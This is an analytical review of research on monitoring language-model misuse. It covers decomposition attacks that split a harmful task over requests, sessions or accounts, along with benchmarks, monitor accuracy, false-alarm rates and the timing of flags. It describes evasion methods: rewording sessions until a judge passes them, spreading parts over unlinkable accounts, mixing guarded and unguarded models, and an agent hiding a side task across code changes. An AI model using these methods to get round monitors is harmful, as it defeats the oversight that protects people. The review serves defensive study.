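Their monitor scores every prompt for harmfulness and keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious ones. A language model then reads those prompts together and judges the user. Reading the saved prompts raised the AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) from 0.76 to 0.79 for a version of Llama Guard 3 trained on this attack. It helped the larger Llama 3 70B more, raising the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86.

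A monitor that kept only the most recent prompts missed earlier harmful ones when the history was long. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better, but at 90 percent recall, precision was still between 13 and 19 percent, so more than four in five flags were wrong. An appendix calls this share of wrong flags a false-positive rate, a term that usually means the share of harmless users flagged, which could be much lower.

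Instead of choosing between sessions, tasks and sequences, a provider might try giving a model the user's entire history. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests this with CSTM-Bench, a set of 26 attacks on company AI agents and 28 harmless histories. Half of the harmless histories resemble attacks, for example by ending a long run of routine approvals with another request for approval.

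Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each history in three ways. In the first, it judged every session separately, and one suspicious session was enough to flag the history. In the second, it read the full log at once. In the third, it read a buffer of up to 50 entries that a ranking program had selected as most informative.

In a second version of the test, another Claude model reworded the suspicious sessions until the per-session judge accepted them or the model ran out of attempts. The rewording had to keep concrete traces such as file paths and web addresses.

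| What the model read | Attacks caught, original (of 26) | Attacks caught, reworded (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary histories (of 14) | False alarms, attack-like histories (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Selected entries | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

After the rewording, the per-session judge found nothing suspicious in 12 of the attacks. The full-log reader caught five of those 12, which no check on single sessions could have done. But it missed six attacks in which the per-session judge still flagged at least one session. Even the longest log took up less than 15 percent of the model's context window. Azarafrooz concludes that the suspicious sessions were surrounded by so much ordinary-looking work that the model judged the whole log to be routine.

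An earlier study cited by Pramod and colleagues also supports this. In that 2026 study, by Hills and colleagues, a coding agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. The only monitor that caught the task kept track of accumulating suspicion, while those that were just given more of the history missed it.

The selected entries did best in CSTM-Bench, but it is unclear why. Azarafrooz attributes the result to the buffer leaving out harmless traffic. Each attack history contained only 22 to 40 messages, and the buffer had 50 places, so it could have held every message unless the program divided messages into smaller pieces. If it did hold them all, the improvement might have come from the order of the entries or from the instructions, which were different for this reader.

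Azarafrooz warns that the samples are too small to measure the differences between readers precisely. All the models came from one company, and nobody tuned their instructions. The rewording targeted the per-session judge, so a drop in that judge's score was expected. The drop in the full-log reader's score is more informative because the rewording did not target that reader.

Providers can also train a classifier on patterns of activity instead of asking a language model to read the history. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) recreates 24 reported cyber campaigns, including GTG-1002, as sets of separate sessions. Its software connects actions that belong to the same session or involve the same file or address, and a classifier labels each action as harmful or harmless. Seven classifiers reached F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96 on attacks chosen because their separate prompts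 got past a safety judge. However, a language model wrote the harmless sessions, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that these may differ from the attacks in unmeasured ways. If so, a classifier could score well by recognising the artificial sessions.

### False alarms add up over many sessions

False alarms add up over sessions just as they do over requests. If each harmless session has a 1 percent chance of being flagged, and errors are independent, a harmless user has a 63 percent chance of being flagged at least once in 100 sessions (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

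Some monitors wrongly flag less than 1 percent of ordinary sessions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model works. It flagged 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions at one setting and 0.09 percent at a stricter one. If errors were independent, a user with 100 such sessions would have about a 43 percent chance of at least one flag at the first setting and about a 9 percent chance at the stricter one.

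The stricter setting lowered recall on a separate set of 1,000 harmful requests from 78.7 to 67.6 percent. Harmless users who work in security would also get far more false alarms than other programmers. Even at the stricter setting, the classifier flagged 2 percent of harmless cybersecurity requests, so someone who sent 100 of them would have an 87 percent chance of at least one flag.

False alarms are unlikely to be independent across a user's sessions. If the same people trigger most of them, a rate of 1 percent per session affects fewer than 63 percent of users but affects those users repeatedly. At the extreme, 1 percent of harmless users would be flagged in every session and the other 99 percent never. An evaluator who reports only the rate per session cannot distinguish these situations. The test set therefore needs whole histories of harmless users, including people in professions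 whose work resembles misuse.

CSTM-Bench has such histories, although they are short and artificial. The per-session judge flagged 12 of the 28 harmless histories. They averaged about 17 sessions each, so an independent error rate of roughly 3 percent per session would be enough to produce that result.

A provider could wait for several flags, say five, before acting. With the same 1 percent error rate, only about 0.3 percent of harmless users would get that many in 100 sessions. But someone who splits a task into four harmless-looking parts might never do so either. Magnet avoids this problem because it counts different capabilities, whether or not the sessions that supplied them looked suspicious.

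But Magnet's own errors can add up in the same way, because nothing ever leaves the inventory. Suppose the language model wrongly marks each of the four capabilities for T in 1 percent of a harmless user's sessions, and the errors are independent. After 100 sessions, each capability has a 63 percent chance of being in the inventory, and there is about a 53 percent chance that at least three of the four are in it. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of at least three would be only 0.3 percent after 100 sessions, but about 53 percent after 1,000.

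Correct marks also accumulate for harmless users, since a programmer may obtain several of the listed capabilities over a year for unrelated projects. Removing old entries would limit both problems, but Magnet would then lose its record of the early parts of a slow attack. Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions only to attack histories in their tests, so their results do not show how often Magnet would flag a harmless user after hundreds of sessions.

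### Most flags are wrong when misusers are rare

Half the cases in Magnet's test were attacks, so its precision there is weak evidence of how precise it would be in a real service. If 100 of a service's million users were malicious, a monitor with 75 percent recall that flagged 1 percent of harmless users would flag 75 malicious users and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.7 percent of its flags would be correct.

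Magnet's measured false-positive rate was higher than 1 percent, at 3.6 percent (six false alarms in 168 harmless cases). At that rate, only about 0.2 percent of its flags would be correct, compared with 95.5 percent on the balanced test set.

The assumed share of harmful cases can matter more than the quality of the detector. The best detector in *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue AI agents, has 95.4 percent recall and a 5.6 percent false-positive rate. The paper calculates that about 60 percent of its alerts would be right, assuming that 8.1 percent of cases are harmful. If one case in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 0.2 percent would be right.

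The results of Mehta and colleagues show the same effect. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 over all the campaigns together, but only 0.06 on a campaign with very few harmful actions. Its accuracy on that campaign was still about 95 percent, because nearly all the actions were harmless and it labelled most of them correctly. But the 5 percent it got wrong far outnumbered the few harmful actions it correctly detected.

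Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious and a monitor catches 75 percent of malicious users. For at least half of its flags to be correct, it can flag at most about one harmless user in 13,000. A test with 168 harmless cases cannot confirm such a low rate, because even with no false alarms, the true rate could be almost 2 percent. An evaluator would need about 40,000 harmless histories with no false alarms to be reasonably confident that the rate was low enough.

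A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if it only decides which users get a closer look. Alfano and colleagues note that developers often use a classifier that needs few resources to select interactions for a check that needs more. Suppose a second check on the 10,000 or so flagged users caught 90 percent of the misusers among them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. It would leave about 68 misusers and 100 harmless users, so about 40 percent of the remaining flags would be right. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both tend to mistake security testers for attackers, the second will remove fewer false alarms.

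The closer look also reduces privacy, since a person or a program has to read the conversations of thousands of harmless people. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which concerns psychological risks in chatbot conversations, recommends measuring the model's responses rather than its users, and warns against using such detections to judge particular people. Magnet also uses only the responses, but it is meant to judge particular people. When fewer than 1 percent of flags are correct, a provider has good reason to treat a flag as grounds for review rather than a ban.

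### Harms missing from the list

An inventory contains only the capabilities that experts have listed. Isak and Dressman compare this to detecting known malicious software by its signature, which is precise and easy to explain but does not extend to new kinds of attack. They measured Magnet's 75 percent recall on attacks that the list was designed to cover. If the list covered half of the attacks on a real service and Magnet missed all the others, its overall recall would be 37.5 percent.

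There may be several ways to cause even a known harm, and each may require different capabilities. To measure how much this matters, an evaluator could have one group of experts write the list and another group, who have not seen it, design the test attacks. Recall on those attacks would better predict how Magnet would perform against unknown attackers. Isak and Dressman leave automatic discovery of new combinations to future work.

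The inventory also covers only what one provider's models have supplied. If a misuser combines a guarded model with a weak one, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the guarded model's provider might see only one of four capabilities, however well it tracked the user. Lowering the threshold to one in four would flag the misuser, but it would also flag every other user who had ever obtained any of the listed capabilities.

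Isak and Dressman, like Brown and colleagues, assume that each person uses one stable account. If someone divides the parts among several accounts, each account has a shorter inventory, and all of them may stay below the threshold.

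## When in a sequence a monitor should flag harm

Magnet flags a user once enough of the listed capabilities have accumulated. To prevent the harm, however, a provider needs the flag before the user has finished. If the flag comes too early, the monitor may stop work that would have turned out harmless. Recall doesn't measure this timing, because a flag counts the same anywhere in a harmful sequence.

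### Monitors that reread the history

Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). At each new request, the monitor rereads all the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful aim, and halts the conversation if the estimate crosses a threshold. According to a summary by Pramod and colleagues, who built their benchmark on this work, ten models were tested as the monitor, and a small model with a carefully designed prompt did better than reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. The prompt included either worked examples or an instruction to reason before answering.

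That result comes from the DecomposedHarm dataset. Its section on agents has 582 harmful sequences, which people checked, and 583 harmless ones. The harmful sequences contain three to 13 requests, with a median of seven. In each one, the request that makes the harmful goal achievable is marked, and in 479 of the 582 it is the last request.

Chen and colleagues count a flag as correct if it comes at or before the mark and as a miss if it comes later. A monitor that flags the first request of a harmful sequence therefore gets full credit, even if that request shows no sign of harm. It loses credit only for false alarms on harmless sequences.

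Pramod and colleagues confirmed on nine models that a monitor that reread the whole conversation always separated harmful from harmless sequences better than one that saw only the latest message, by 0.03 to 0.09 in AUC. The recommended prompts worked less well. With each of the four prompts that included worked examples, Gemma 4 gave the maximum score to so many harmless sequences that no threshold kept false alarms below 10 percent. Telling the model to reason first made its output 38 to 113 times as long, and it raised the AUC slightly for Gemma 4 but lowered it slightly for Qwen3.6.

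Rereading also takes a lot of compute. Over 30 messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads everything so far at each message processes 465 messages' worth of text (1 + 2 + … + 30), while a monitor that reads each message once processes 30. Small models reduce the compute needed, and the smallest that Pramod and colleagues tried, with two billion parameters, still reached an AUC of at least 0.90 on split tasks.

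Monitors may also become unreliable on very long histories. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, lengthened transcripts of a simulated bank-transfer task. Beyond about 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than harmful ones. The result comes from one task, but it is a reason to test a sequential monitor on histories as long as those it will process in use.

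### The harm window

A monitor that reads only requests cannot detect whether the agent has done anything harmful yet. Pramod and colleagues therefore had Gemma 4 turn the requests in DecomposedHarm into full transcripts, in which an agent answers each request and uses simulated tools. They then compared the timing of each monitor's first flag with the timing of the agent's actions.

Their harm window opens at the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. Searching public sources does not open the window, and neither does drafting something the agent never sends. The table applies these rules to a generic sequence of 30 messages.

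| Message | What happens | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | The user requests harmless-looking parts and the agent supplies them | Early |
| 11 | The user makes the request that leads to the first harmful action | Early |
| 12 | The agent announces that action, which opens the window | In time |
| 13–19 | The agent carries it out and continues with further requests | In time |
| 20 | The agent commits to the overall goal | In time |
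| 21 | The agent carries out the goal, which closes the window | In time |
| 22–30 | The agent reports back and finishes | Late |

Only the first flag counts, so a monitor that flags message 5 and then message 12 is classified as early. The window in this example is ten messages long, the median for the split tasks in the benchmark. The longest windows are 60 messages long.

The benchmark also covers prompt injection, in which someone hides a harmful instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email. In these cases, the agent usually goes from its first harmful commitment to the finished goal in two messages. With Gemma 4, a monitor that judged the agent's latest action in light of the whole history first flagged harm within that window in 95 percent of cases. Timing the flag is much harder when evidence builds up gradually.

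### High recall with poor timing

On split tasks, most monitors running on Gemma 4 caught 78 to 96 percent of harmful sequences while flagging at most 10 percent of harmless ones. But only 14 to 50 percent of harmful sequences got their first flag inside the window, and nearly all the other first flags came before it.

Even those timing figures are optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best timing on the test data. They also report results with thresholds set beforehand on 58 separate harmless sequences. The table shows where the first flags fell with these preset thresholds, and the last column gives the optimistic figure. Two of the monitors use a prompt from Chen and colleagues, one in its original form and the other reworded to ask about the agent's action.

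| What the monitor judges | Early | In time | Late | Never flagged | In time, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious quotes picked from the history | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 49.5% |
| Agent's latest action (Chen prompt, reworded) | 58.7% | 34.2% | 0.3% | 6.8% | 34.2% |
| Latest agent message, without the history | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% | 33.4% |
| Agent's latest action, given the history | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 43.3% |
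| Overall aim, given the history | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 16.6% |
| Overall aim (Chen prompt, original) | 90.6% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 13.6% |

The threshold changes the monitors' ranking as well as their scores. The monitor that judges the agent's latest action given the history ranks second at its best threshold but fourth when the threshold is set beforehand. A provider has to set its threshold before it sees the attacks, so the first four columns are a better guide to what it could expect.

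Different monitors also do best on recall and on timing. The monitor that judges the overall aim given the history caught 94 percent of harmful sequences but flagged fewer than 4 percent in time. The one that sees only the latest message caught 78 percent and flagged 33 percent in time. A likely reason is that a few requests can be enough to suggest an aim, whereas a monitor that judges actions has less to flag until the agent acts. Because Pramod and colleagues define the window by the agent's actions, their measure suits monitors that judge actions.

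Part of the difference comes from how flags on the user's messages are counted. The monitors that judge the overall aim score those messages too, and they often raise their first flag on message 11 of the example, just before the agent's first harmful commitment. Such a flag counts as early, even though it would stop the agent at almost the ideal moment. When Pramod and colleagues counted only scores on the agent's own messages, the share flagged in time by the monitor that judges the aim given the history rose from 16.6 to 41.0 percent at its best threshold. With the threshold set beforehand, the share rose only from 3.8 to 16.1 percent, so most of that monitor's flags did come well before the window.

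The researchers examined 21 early flags, seven from each of three monitors, all raised more than one message before the window. Eighteen were on preparation that the rules deliberately exclude, such as drafting a deceptive document. Two were on actions that were already harmful, which means the label was a few messages late. One had no connection to any harm. Most early flags therefore seem to have had a real basis, although with so small a sample, the share of baseless flags could be as high as about 24 percent.

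### When the model refuses at the last moment

Pramod and colleagues also tested whether monitors respond to what an agent does or to how harmful the conversation sounds. They made three copies of each of 548 harmful transcripts. Each copy matches the original until the agent refuses to continue, which ends the transcript. In one copy the agent refuses at its first harmful commitment (message 12 in the example), in another when it would have committed to the overall goal (message 20), and in the third somewhere in between.

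The table shows how often monitors running on Gemma 4 flagged the copies in which the agent refused only at the overall goal.

| What the monitor judges | First flag before any harmful commitment | First flag between that commitment and the refusal | First flag on the refusal | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message, without the history | 28.1% | 36.9% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Suspicious quotes picked from the history | 36.3% | 41.6% | 0.4% | 78.3% |
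| Agent's latest action, given the history | 46.9% | 35.8% | 0% | 82.7% |
| Overall aim, given the history | 88.0% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 97.1% |

Some of these flags are correct. An agent that refuses at message 20 may already have done something harmful at message 12, which a monitor should still flag. Such cases, counted in the second column of figures, make up more than 40% of the flags from the monitor that judges the agent's latest action given the history.

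The copies in which the agent refuses at its first harmful commitment are a stricter test, because according to the labels the agent has done nothing harmful. On most models, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies, although their thresholds kept false alarms on ordinary harmless sequences to 10 percent. They almost never flagged the refusal itself. The text before the refusal is the same as in the original transcript, so these are the same early flags as before, and the test mostly confirms that these monitors flag early.

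The monitor in the table that judges the overall aim gave the refusal an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10. When an agent refuses, it usually states its concern, for example that the requests look like fraud. A monitor that has to judge the user's aim can take this as confirmation that the aim is harmful, which is true in these transcripts.

Pramod and colleagues nevertheless count these flags as false alarms, since the agent was about to stop anyway and each flag takes up reviewers' time. They acknowledge that the monitor has grounds for suspicion. Flagging a refusal achieves nothing if the flag only blocks the agent's next action, but it may be valuable if the flag also alerts a reviewer to the user, because someone who meets a refusal can try again elsewhere. After a refusal, one operator in the Cisco Talos logs tried again with an uncensored model.

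The copies are based on earlier labels, which the researchers later revised. The first harmful commitment stayed the same in only 212 of the 548 transcripts and moved in 294, typically three messages later. Many of the refusals therefore come slightly before the agent would have done anything harmful under the final labels. In those cases, a flag before the refusal is even earlier, relative to the harm, than it first appeared.

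### Whether an early flag is a mistake

Other researchers reward early flags. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, measure how many turns before the model's first harmful reply a monitor raises the alarm, and treat a longer lead as better if false alarms stay low. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* likewise counts the earliest alarm as best among detectors with high accuracy. Both concern conversations in which a user works towards a harmful reply, and an alarm raised after that reply is too late to prevent it.

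There is a good case for flagging a sequence before the harm occurs. A provider that wrongly stops a user can apologise and let them continue, but nobody can take back stolen data. Preparation is also evidence. An investigator who found someone drafting a fraudulent document would be unlikely to wait for them to send it before acting.

The argument against crediting early flags is that a monitor can raise them without recognising harm. *StepShield* tested a detector that used 847 fixed patterns on agents that stray from their assigned task into harmful actions. The detector caught 86 percent of the harmful runs, but on average its first alarm came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Its timing was no better than chance, and it also flagged 78 percent of matching harmless runs. *StepShield* therefore gives no credit for a flag before the first harmful step.

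*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among published monitors. The two that missed the fewest harmful runs, 4.7 and 8.2 percent, also flagged 65 and 59 percent of safe runs.

A formal guarantee can have the same weakness. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes how to set a monitor's threshold so that it stops a chosen share of attacks in time. If a provider has 100 known attacks and wants to stop at least 95 percent of future ones before the first harmful reply, it picks the most lenient threshold that stops 96 of the 100 in time. The guarantee holds if future attacks resemble the known ones in a precise statistical sense. But it covers only lateness, so a monitor could satisfy it by ending every conversation before it starts, as Zhang and colleagues point out. How many harmless conversations the monitor interrupts depends on how well its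 score separates them from attacks.

The best way to tell useful caution from error is therefore to measure false alarms on similar harmless sequences. By that standard, the early flags in the Oxford benchmark are informative. The monitor that judges the overall aim given the history flagged 89 percent of harmful sequences early but only 8 percent of harmless ones at any point. The alarms in *SafeDream* came 1.1 to 1.2 turns early on average, with false-positive rates of 7 to 8 percent on harmless conversations about the same topics.

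Neither comparison includes many people who make the same preparations and then do nothing wrong. Suppose 100 users begin identically and five go on to cause harm. A monitor with access to only the beginning cannot distinguish the two groups, so it cannot flag the five early without also flagging the other 95. Waiting would let it distinguish them, at the risk of acting too late.

Gu and colleagues tested monitors on 327 pairs of runs, each with a harmful and a safe run of the same task. Before being trained on when to intervene, a small language model flagged both runs in 55 percent of pairs. After training, it flagged both in 16.5 percent and judged both correctly in 75.5 percent. Better monitors can therefore reduce the conflict between catching harm and avoiding false alarms, although the two runs in a pair do not necessarily begin identically.

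Their monitor can also ask a question instead of stopping the agent. Training rewards it most for letting the agent continue until a risk becomes visible, asking the user to clarify while an answer could still avert the harm, and stopping the agent at the last step where that would help. Asking a question suits the preparatory steps that triggered most of the early flags in the Oxford sample. Being asked what a draft is for barely inconveniences a harmless user, though someone planning misuse can lie in reply.

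Gu and colleagues do not apply this graded approach when they score timing. They count a flag as timely only at the last preventable step or one step before it, and as early if it comes two or more steps before. If a risk became visible four steps before the harm, the monitor would earn credit in training for asking a question immediately, but the question would count as early in the evaluation. An evaluator could avoid this by reporting early questions, early reviews and early blocks separately, since each burdens a harmless user to a different degree.

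### Synthetic transcripts and uncertain labels

Gemma 4 wrote every agent message in the split-task transcripts and invented every tool result. It was also given the harmful goal, to show what each request was for. As a result, the simulated agent sometimes pursued the goal before the user had asked for it, which a real agent might not do. The researchers had Gemma 4 rewrite 50 harmful transcripts without the goal, and one monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before. This is some evidence that the monitor's recall did not depend on clues introduced by giving Gemma 4 the goal, but it does not show that real agents would produce windows of the same length.

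Another language model, Claude Opus 5, decided where each window opens. When a second instance of the same model labelled 40 of the transcripts again, it chose the same message in 37. GPT-5.6 Sol, from a different developer, did so in only 27, and most of the disagreements between the two models were about whether an action was harmful. Such disagreements could change the timing scores considerably. Opening the window four messages earlier raised the share of flags that came in time by 14 to 27 percentage points across five monitors at their best thresholds, though it did not change how the monitors ranked.

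The transcripts are also fixed, so the simulated attacker never reacts to the monitor. In a small extra test, a language model reworded the agent's messages in transcripts that a monitor had flagged, but it could not change the agent's actions. It got at most two of 40 split tasks past the monitor. A real attacker could change the requests and therefore the actions, so this is weak evidence of how well the monitors would work in use.

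Each sequence is in a single transcript. Pramod and colleagues name tasks spread over several sessions as the natural next step, but their harm window would not always apply to these tasks because it requires the agent to do something harmful. If a user collects harmless answers in separate sessions and combines them elsewhere, the agent never commits to the harmful goal, so there is no harm window. Even in the existing benchmark, Claude Opus 5 found no harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts, and the researchers left these out of the timing scores.

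For tasks like these, an evaluator would need a different deadline, such as the moment the user receives the last necessary part. In the example of a task T with parts A, B and C, a monitor would have to flag the user before the model supplied C.

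## When a provider cannot tell which sessions belong together

To flag a user before the model supplies C, a provider must know that the person already has A and B. If the person requests C through a second account, as in the example of task T, the provider cannot learn this from a per-account inventory like Magnet's. A provider can therefore assess a whole task only as well as it can link accounts and sessions.

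Sun and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University, distinguish between linkable groups and access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example because they came from one account. An access coalition is the person or people who can put the answers together. One coalition can control many linkable groups, and one group can contain requests from several coalitions, as when colleagues share an account. A split task passes unnoticed if the provider's groups are too small, but if they are too large, unrelated people's requests may add up to something that looks harmful.

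### The two-worlds argument

Suppose three accounts make one request each, for A, B and C, and the provider has no evidence connecting them. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers into T, or the accounts might belong to three strangers who each need one part for an ordinary project. The wording, arrival times and account details are the same in both cases.

Sun and colleagues prove that no rule based only on those records can act differently in the two worlds. When the first request arrives, the records are identical, so the rule makes the same decision in both worlds. (If the rule involves chance, the proof uses the same random draws in both.) The records are therefore still identical when the second and third requests arrive.

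| Provider's decisions | One person controls all three accounts | Three strangers control them |
|---|---|---|
| Answer all three requests | The person has T | All three get what they need |
| Answer A and B, refuse C | The person does not have T | A harmless user gets no answer |

A better monitor would not change this, because suspicion scores, summaries, draft answers and readings of the model's internal activity all come from the same requests, so they are the same in both worlds too.

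The proof assumes that an attacker can use accounts the provider cannot link and combine the answers outside the service. It also assumes that each part of the task is acceptable on its own, and that the provider has no independent evidence of where the answers go.

The argument shows that requests A, B and C could come from one person or from several strangers, but not that the two are equally likely. If strangers hardly ever asked for all three in the same week, a provider that saw all three requests could reasonably suspect one person. It would sometimes be wrong, so the practical question is how many harmless requests it would have to block.

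### The cost in harmless requests

Sun and colleagues calculate this cost for the case where every request for a given part is equally likely to be the attacker's. They assume the provider has every other advantage, including unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of which part each request would supply.

Suppose harmless users make 20 requests for A, 30 for B and 10 for C, and the attacker makes one for each. Blocking any one part stops the attack, so the provider does best to choose C, which the fewest harmless users want. If it tosses a coin and blocks every request for C on heads, it stops the attack half the time and blocks five harmless requests on average. In general, the lowest attack success rate it can achieve is

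attack success rate = 1 − B / D

The formula gives the attacker's success rate for the least protected task. B is the average number of harmless requests that the provider blocks, and D is the number of harmless requests for each task's least requested part, added up over all tasks. The success rate reaches zero when B equals D. The formula assumes that the attacker asks for each part once and that tasks have no parts in common.

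In the researchers' data, D is 1,998 and there are 11,393 harmless requests, so a provider would have to block 17.5 percent of the harmless requests to stop every attack. If it could block only 1 percent, or about 114 requests, the attacker would succeed about 94 percent of the time on the least protected task (1 − 114/1,998).

The provider can block far fewer harmless requests if harmless users ask from established accounts and the attacker uses new ones. Blocking requests from new accounts for one part of each task would then stop every attack, along with about 0.8 percent of the harmless requests. Sun and colleagues also spread the harmless requests over accounts at random in 800 different ways. When the same rule could block no more than 1 percent of the harmless requests, the median attack success rate was 80 percent. Protection weakens further if attackers can try repeatedly.

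### A test of ten policies

Sun and colleagues then tested whether actual monitors could protect a service without blocking too much harmless use. They measured how many tasks the attacker completed when each policy could block at most 1 percent of matched harmless requests and 0.5 percent of ordinary traffic. A matched request asks for the same functionality as part of an attack, but nobody combines the answers into a harmful task. Without such requests in the test, a monitor could score well by blocking everyone who asked about a sensitive subject.

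The tasks are synthetic programming problems in cybersecurity. A task qualified if two commercial models refused it whole, a local model without safeguards could not complete it alone, and the answers to its parts worked when combined. Of the 262 tasks that qualified, 91 had at least ten matched requests for every part. Language models wrote the 11,393 matched requests, and the researchers kept only those whose answers passed the same automatic tests as the attacker's. The ordinary traffic came mostly from real ChatGPT conversations.

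The final comparison used 21 of the 91 tasks, because the researchers needed the others for training and for setting thresholds. They added 23 tasks of kinds that were new to the policies. The ten policies included a baseline with no defence and a ledger with perfect information about which part each request would supply. All ten stayed within the limit on ordinary requests.

| Policy | Tasks completed, familiar kinds | Matched requests blocked | Tasks completed, new kinds | Matched requests blocked |
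|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns in each request | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety classifier for each request | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of similar requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of earlier requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
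| Ledger written by a language model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known parts | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Ledger with perfect knowledge of parts | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy either failed to stop most attacks or blocked too many matched requests. The running summary stopped nearly all attacks of new kinds, but it also blocked almost two thirds of the matched requests. Poorly chosen thresholds only partly explain these results. Even with the best thresholds the researchers could find in hindsight, attackers completed 96 percent of the new tasks under the 1 percent limit and 60 percent under a 10 percent limit.

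To stop split-up attacks without blocking other users, a provider needs to know which accounts belong together. The perfect ledger added up the parts that all users had received and blocked any request that would complete a task. It stopped every attack but also blocked about a quarter of the matched requests. When Sun and colleagues kept a separate ledger for each account, it blocked no matched requests, but every attack succeeded because each request came from a new account. A ledger for each access coalition would stop every attack and block nobody else, but only the evaluator can keep one. All three ledgers identify the parts perfectly and differ only in whose answers they add up.

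The results for the other policies are weaker evidence. Four of them used a small language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched requests began with background text longer than that, so the model rarely reached the question. Better versions of those policies might have done better.

The test also builds in the formula's assumption that the attacker's requests are indistinguishable from the matched ones. For each part, the researchers rotated which request counted as the attacker's, so that no policy could succeed by recognising a particular wording. The results show how policies perform under that assumption, but not how often it holds on a real service. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that public data do not show who combines answers.

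A provider might also choose to block more harmless requests than the 1 percent limit allows. In one of the simulations, matched requests made up only 0.061 percent of harmless traffic, so the perfect ledger could stop every attack while blocking about 0.016 percent of all harmless requests. Sun and colleagues object that adding unrelated traffic to the total makes any policy appear to block very little. That is a good reason to report the share blocked among matched harmless requests as well as among all harmless requests, since even a tiny share of the total could come almost entirely from security researchers and others who need those answers.

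### TwinGate

Four months earlier, in April 2026, *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) had reported much better results for a defence that ignores which account sent each request. TwinGate looks for requests that seem to serve the same harmful goal. Bowen Sun is the lead author of both papers.

It measures how close any two requests are with two small language models, each of which converts a request into a list of numbers. One model places requests with similar literal meanings close together. The researchers trained the other on harmful goals they had split up, teaching it to place the parts of each goal close together, even if they were about different subjects, and harmless requests farther away.

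TwinGate first checks whether a new request has nearly the same literal meaning as an earlier one. If so, it repeats its earlier decision, which prevents false alarms when many people ask the same common question. Otherwise, it compares the request's apparent purpose with that of every stored request and blocks the new request if any stored one is close enough. The first part of a new task usually gets through because there is nothing to compare it with. In one test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers.

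The data include 8,681 harmful goals, about 250,000 harmless goals and about 604,000 separate harmless requests. The same models split the harmful and harmless goals, so TwinGate could not tell them apart by writing style. On goals held back from training, it blocked at least one part of more than 76 percent of the harmful goals and fewer than 0.2 percent of the harmless requests. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests wrongly blocked more than 10 percent. In a simulation, attackers succeeded 99 percent of the time without TwinGate and at most 18 percent with it, even when they knew exactly how it worked.

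This test meets the theorem's assumption that accounts are unlinkable, since TwinGate receives no account information. But its harmless traffic comes from general collections of instructions and conversations, not from requests matched to the harmful ones, so the false-positive rate mostly reflects requests about other topics. TwinGate also does not check whether the same person sent two related requests, or whether the earlier one was harmful. If one stranger asked for B and another then asked for C, it could block the request for C because it resembles the request for B.

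When Sun and colleagues included TwinGate in their own test, no setting that met both limits blocked anything. Settings that met only the limit on matched requests blocked 43 to 63 percent of ordinary traffic. The first version of this test was unfair to TwinGate because it read only the first 64 tokens of requests that typically had more than 1,300.

After the researchers fixed this and two other faults, TwinGate's measure of purpose could distinguish requests for parts of the harmful tasks from ordinary requests fairly well (an AUC of 0.78). But it could not distinguish the original attack requests from the matched harmless ones (0.50, the same as guessing), because it reflected what a request would supply and not what the user would do with the answer. TwinGate still blocked nothing within the two limits.

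### Intent-aligned retrieval

Researchers at the University of Waterloo take a similar approach in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, but have a language model judge the related requests together. To show why such requests are hard to link, they describe a harmless robotics project whose owner might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary text search would not connect these questions, because they differ in wording and subject.

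The researchers therefore trained a small search model to place questions that serve the same goal close together. For each new question, it retrieves up to five related ones from a store of earlier questions. A second language model, the judge, then reads them all and decides whether they jointly serve a harmful goal.

The test used 334 goals, half of them harmful, from the data that Chen and colleagues built for their sequential monitor. The goals had 2,005 parts in all, which a language model reworded. The table shows the results with five retrieved questions.

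| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.1% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0% | 14.4% |
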